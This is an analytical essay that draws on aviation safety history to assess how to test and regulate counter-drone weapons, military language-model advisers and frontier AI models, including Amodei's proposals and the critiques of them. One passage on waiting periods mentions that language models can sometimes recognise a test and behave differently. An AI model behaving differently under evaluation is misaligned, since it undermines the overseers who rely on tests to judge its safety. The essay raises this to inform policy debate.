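Other writers recommend aviation's practices more than its mathematics. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) says that anonymous reports that don't lead to punishment reveal problems before they cause accidents. Michael O'Connor (2023), a former Air Force flight test engineer, argues that AI developers can learn from the long and often lethal history of flight testing.

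For a 2020 report on AI in aviation, Will Hunt interviewed experts to find out whether competition was pushing companies to cut corners on safety. Hunt found little evidence of such a "race to the bottom", and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, highlights the industry's measured approach of starting with uses that aren't critical to safety. This is encouraging, but the companies Hunt studied already had a strict regulator. US developers of language models don't need a certificate to release one, so competition could affect them differently.

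### Five conditions

The older methods relied on five conditions:

- **A bounded task.** TCAS chooses from a short list of vertical instructions, so engineers could simulate all of them.
- **A measurable failure.** A near mid-air collision has a definition in feet, and a computer can count how many occur.
- **Data on normal operation.** Nine months of radar recordings supplied the US encounter model.
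- **Slow change.** More than ten years separated versions 7.0 and 7.1 of TCAS.
- **An authority able to refuse.** The FAA can keep an airliner out of service.

The older systems didn't always meet these conditions either. SAGE's testers had no data on a real attack, and the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but didn't know enough about MCAS to do so. The table applies the conditions to two newer uses of AI.

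| Condition | Counter-drone weapon | Language model advising a staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Mostly | Only if its users restrict it |
| Measurable failure | Yes | For some tasks, such as summaries |
| Data on normal operation | Easy to record at each site | Plentiful in peacetime, scarce for a crisis |
| Slow change | No | No |
| Authority able to refuse | Inside the Pentagon, with a broad exemption | Inside the Pentagon, with no weapons review |

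### Shooting down drones

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US Army's space and missile defence command, wants future defences to identify a threat, "auto-select the right interceptor" and destroy the target without involving a person. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said in August 2025, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He expects swarms large enough to overwhelm current defences.

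One existing system, the Marine Corps's MADIS, fits on a vehicle and tracks drones with radar and cameras. It can jam them or fire at them with a Stinger missile or a 30-millimetre cannon. In March 2025 the company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make it more autonomous and add a small drone that hunts other drones.

Testers could measure much of what matters about such a weapon. Suppose the radar at a base sees 200 harmless objects a day, such as birds, helicopters and friendly drones. To show with 95% confidence that the weapon would fire at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them, testers need to see it correctly ignore 30,000 in a row, which takes 150 days. They can leave the gun disconnected and record what it would have shot at, much as Piedmont flew TCAS with its display hidden. Unlike SAGE's testers, who could never do this with bombers, they can also measure the probability of detection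 directly, because small drones are cheap enough to fly by the hundred.

Even a weapon that passes could be dangerous when there are few hostile targets, as Patriot was in 2003. At 1 mistake in 10,000, it would fire at something harmless every 50 days on average. If a hostile drone also came once every 50 days, half of the weapon's targets would be harmless. If 100 drones attacked in one night, nearly all of its targets would be hostile. A good rule would therefore require a person's approval to fire until a large attack begins.

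Enemy drones are harder to test against than birds. Gainey said that adversaries are using autonomy to evade American defences, so recordings of their drones may be out of date within months. Testers must also start counting mistakes again when the software changes, although they can replay the 150 days of recordings through the new version in far less than 150 days.

Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon that defends a base against drones must pass the senior review unless an operator can still stop it. Gainey left open whether an operator could stop the weapon, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the programme could refuse it.

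### Has air defence made weak control seem normal?

Defense One points out that the technology behind Gainey's plan isn't new, because Phalanx has long fired without human permission. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, warn about such precedents. They argue that human control over air defence has become "meaningless" in two ways. First, the systems are so fast and the task so complex that an operator may be unable to deliberate about a particular shot. Second, over decades, each task handed to a machine has made a smaller human role seem acceptable, although no government openly decided that it should be. They fear that this unspoken norm will undermine United Nations talks on requiring meaningful human control of autonomous weapons.

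Their evidence includes a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a study of several shootdowns. The Patriot losses of 2003 support their argument well, because the computer misclassified an aircraft and the crew had learned to trust the computer. Iran Air Flight 655 is weaker support, because the crew got the altitude wrong even though the ship's computers had it right.

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. Dutch-led investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and the launch site to land held by Russian-backed separatists. A Buk launcher normally works with a separate radar vehicle and a command post, but this one appears to have operated alone, using only its own radar, which covers a narrow part of the sky. The investigators never established who was in the crew, and what the crew saw on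 their screens is not publicly known.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's investigation, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but therefore seemed to be approaching. The operator's message to headquarters didn't get through, and he fired without permission. Canada and Ukraine, which lost many citizens, rejected Iran's account as inadequate.

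These two cases are weak evidence that automation eroded human control. In both, as far as anyone knows, people chose the target and fired, but they lacked information. People have made the same mistake with much less automation. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, after flying close enough to see its lights. Bode and Watts selected their cases because they ended in disaster, so we can't tell from them how often operators correctly held their fire.

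Official policy better supports the claim about norms. The Pentagon's directive exempts a whole class of supervised defensive weapons from its senior review, whatever their record. But the Pentagon refused to field the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, and the Air Force restricted Patriot after its second mistake. The norm seems to cover only automatic fire at fast incoming objects.

Counter-drone weapons would stretch this norm. Phalanx has less than a minute to stop a missile, but a propeller-driven drone flying at 100 knots takes six minutes to cover ten nautical miles. A person has time to look at a single drone if radar detects it that far away, so only a swarm justifies fully automatic fire.

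Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the weapon chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's judgement. They consider control at the moment of use more important than control during design. Applying these requirements strictly to each shot would probably rule out using Patriot's automatic mode against a salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators would have no time to question the machine's judgement. A law could instead require operators to meet all three conditions when they decide to switch on the automatic mode. That would give up some control over individual shots but keep a defence that has saved lives.

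### Advising the staff

In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a system that uses language models and other AI to help US commands in Europe and the Pacific plan operations. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House asked for standard tests of military AI. Writing them will be difficult, because the same model might translate a message, summarise reports or recommend which bridge to destroy.

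For some of these tasks, testers can define a failure. For example, they can compare a summary with the original reports and count invented facts. If they find none in 3,000 summaries, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 summary in 1,000 contains one. At 500 summaries a day, that could still mean an invented fact every other day. The result also can't be used to judge the advice on bridges, which is harder to score because a good plan can fail through bad luck and a foolish one can succeed.

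Adaptive stress testing would have a similar problem. The search requires an estimate of how likely each event is. For aircraft manoeuvres, radar data provide this, but nobody has comparable data on what headquarters staff would ask a language model in the first hours of a war. Katz and colleagues note that when data on a new kind of aircraft are missing, modellers must rely on expert judgement. Testers of a military language model would have to do the same for the situations that matter most.

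A command can restore some of the missing conditions by restricting the model. For example, it could allow the model to summarise reports only in a fixed format, with a link to the source of every statement. Testers could then treat it almost as a narrow system. The staff would lose much of the flexibility that made the model attractive, which is justified when the output might help to select a target but not for drafting routine letters.

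Testers could also adapt some of the older methods:

- The risk ratio compares the same encounters with and without an alarm. Two similar teams could plan the same exercise, one with the model and one without, and judges could score the plans without knowing which was which.
- Some baggage scanners show screeners false images of explosives. In exercises, testers could plant wrong recommendations and count how many the staff catch.
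- Staff could report bad advice to an office that has no power to punish them, as pilots report their mistakes to NASA.

The June memorandum may unintentionally help meet one condition. Its ban on unapproved changes by suppliers should keep the version that passed the tests in use, though it could also delay corrections.

The senior review doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, so nobody outside the chain of command has to approve its advice. The main protection is the officer who accepts or rejects each recommendation. That protection is weak if the officer has too little time or information to spot a bad recommendation.

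### An FAA for frontier models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes modelling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei adds that the comparison with aircraft may not hold for long, because the most powerful models may soon be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials".

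Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, sets out five principles for legislation. Each has a rough precedent.

| Proposal | Nearest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before training a model or using it internally | Hazard classification of aircraft software | Developers learn some of a model's abilities only after training it |
| Outside testing, with government power to block | FAA approval of a design | The power would also cover training and internal use |
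| Evaluators inside AI companies | Boeing employees who check designs for the FAA | The evaluators would come from outside |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | The nine-month trial of ACAS Xa | The wait would last 60 to 90 days |
| Limits on how fast the industry's models improve | The phased introduction of TCAS | The aim is to slow the technology itself, not only its spread |

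The power to block training departs furthest from aviation practice. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype but not to build one. The Pentagon's directive is a closer precedent because it requires approval before formal development of some weapons. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, calls the combined proposals "something close to a license to train". A good reason to act this early is that a model can be stolen or cause harm inside the company before its release. But officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

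Putting evaluators inside AI companies addresses the weakness that let the 737 MAX be approved when the FAA's engineers didn't know that Boeing had changed MCAS. Parekh compares the idea to bank supervision, where examiners work on site. But evaluators must also understand what they see, and in 1994 the FAA's own staff lacked the expertise to evaluate baggage-scanner software. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there must be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

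The waiting period has drawn the most precise criticism. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting group's model of AI progress to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two".

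The exact figures depend on a speculative model, but the reasoning behind them is sound. The wait could still be useful for testing. Testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so two months could include far more trials than any airliner ever had. But the trials would cover only situations someone thought to include. Language models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which older systems couldn't do. NORAD's computers, for example, processed a simulated attack in the same way as a real one.

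In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that Amodei's plan doesn't go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

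Aviation is of only limited help with this dispute. Countries agree on common standards for collision alarms because their airliners share airspace and nobody gains from a collision. Governments that expect an advantage from building powerful AI first have more reason to break an agreement.

### Who gains from the rules?

On the day Amodei published the November essay, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier*, 2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the companies want to secure their market position and keep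 out competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argues that Amodei shouldn't set the pace.

The objection has a precedent in airport security. In 1989 Congress made one company's neutron scanner the industry standard, and manufacturers later had to pay for their own certification tests. A hypothetical $20 million test would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could be too expensive for a start-up.

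According to Stanton, Amodei replies that voluntary restraint isn't enough, because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely. This partly answers Karpf, since an outside agency would make the final decisions. A high threshold would also spare small developers. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers to slow the industry by blocking models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards, rather than by capping the computing power used for research. OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, names no government role or means of enforcement, so it gives no authority the power to refuse approval.

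Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes, instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). This spares new companies the cost of approval, but it applies only after harm has occurred, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Aviation uses both approval and liability. Amodei would too, and he doesn't want compliance with the rules to shield companies from lawsuits.

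Anthropic would probably benefit from some versions of these rules, but that doesn't reduce the risks. Whether the rules favour incumbents depends mostly on how Congress writes them. The 1989 law favoured one company, but RTCA published the complete logic of TCAS, so any manufacturer could build a unit and show that it worked. A law on frontier AI could similarly require its tests to be published where secrecy isn't necessary, apply them to every model above the threshold, and provide public funds to pay for them when a small company can't.
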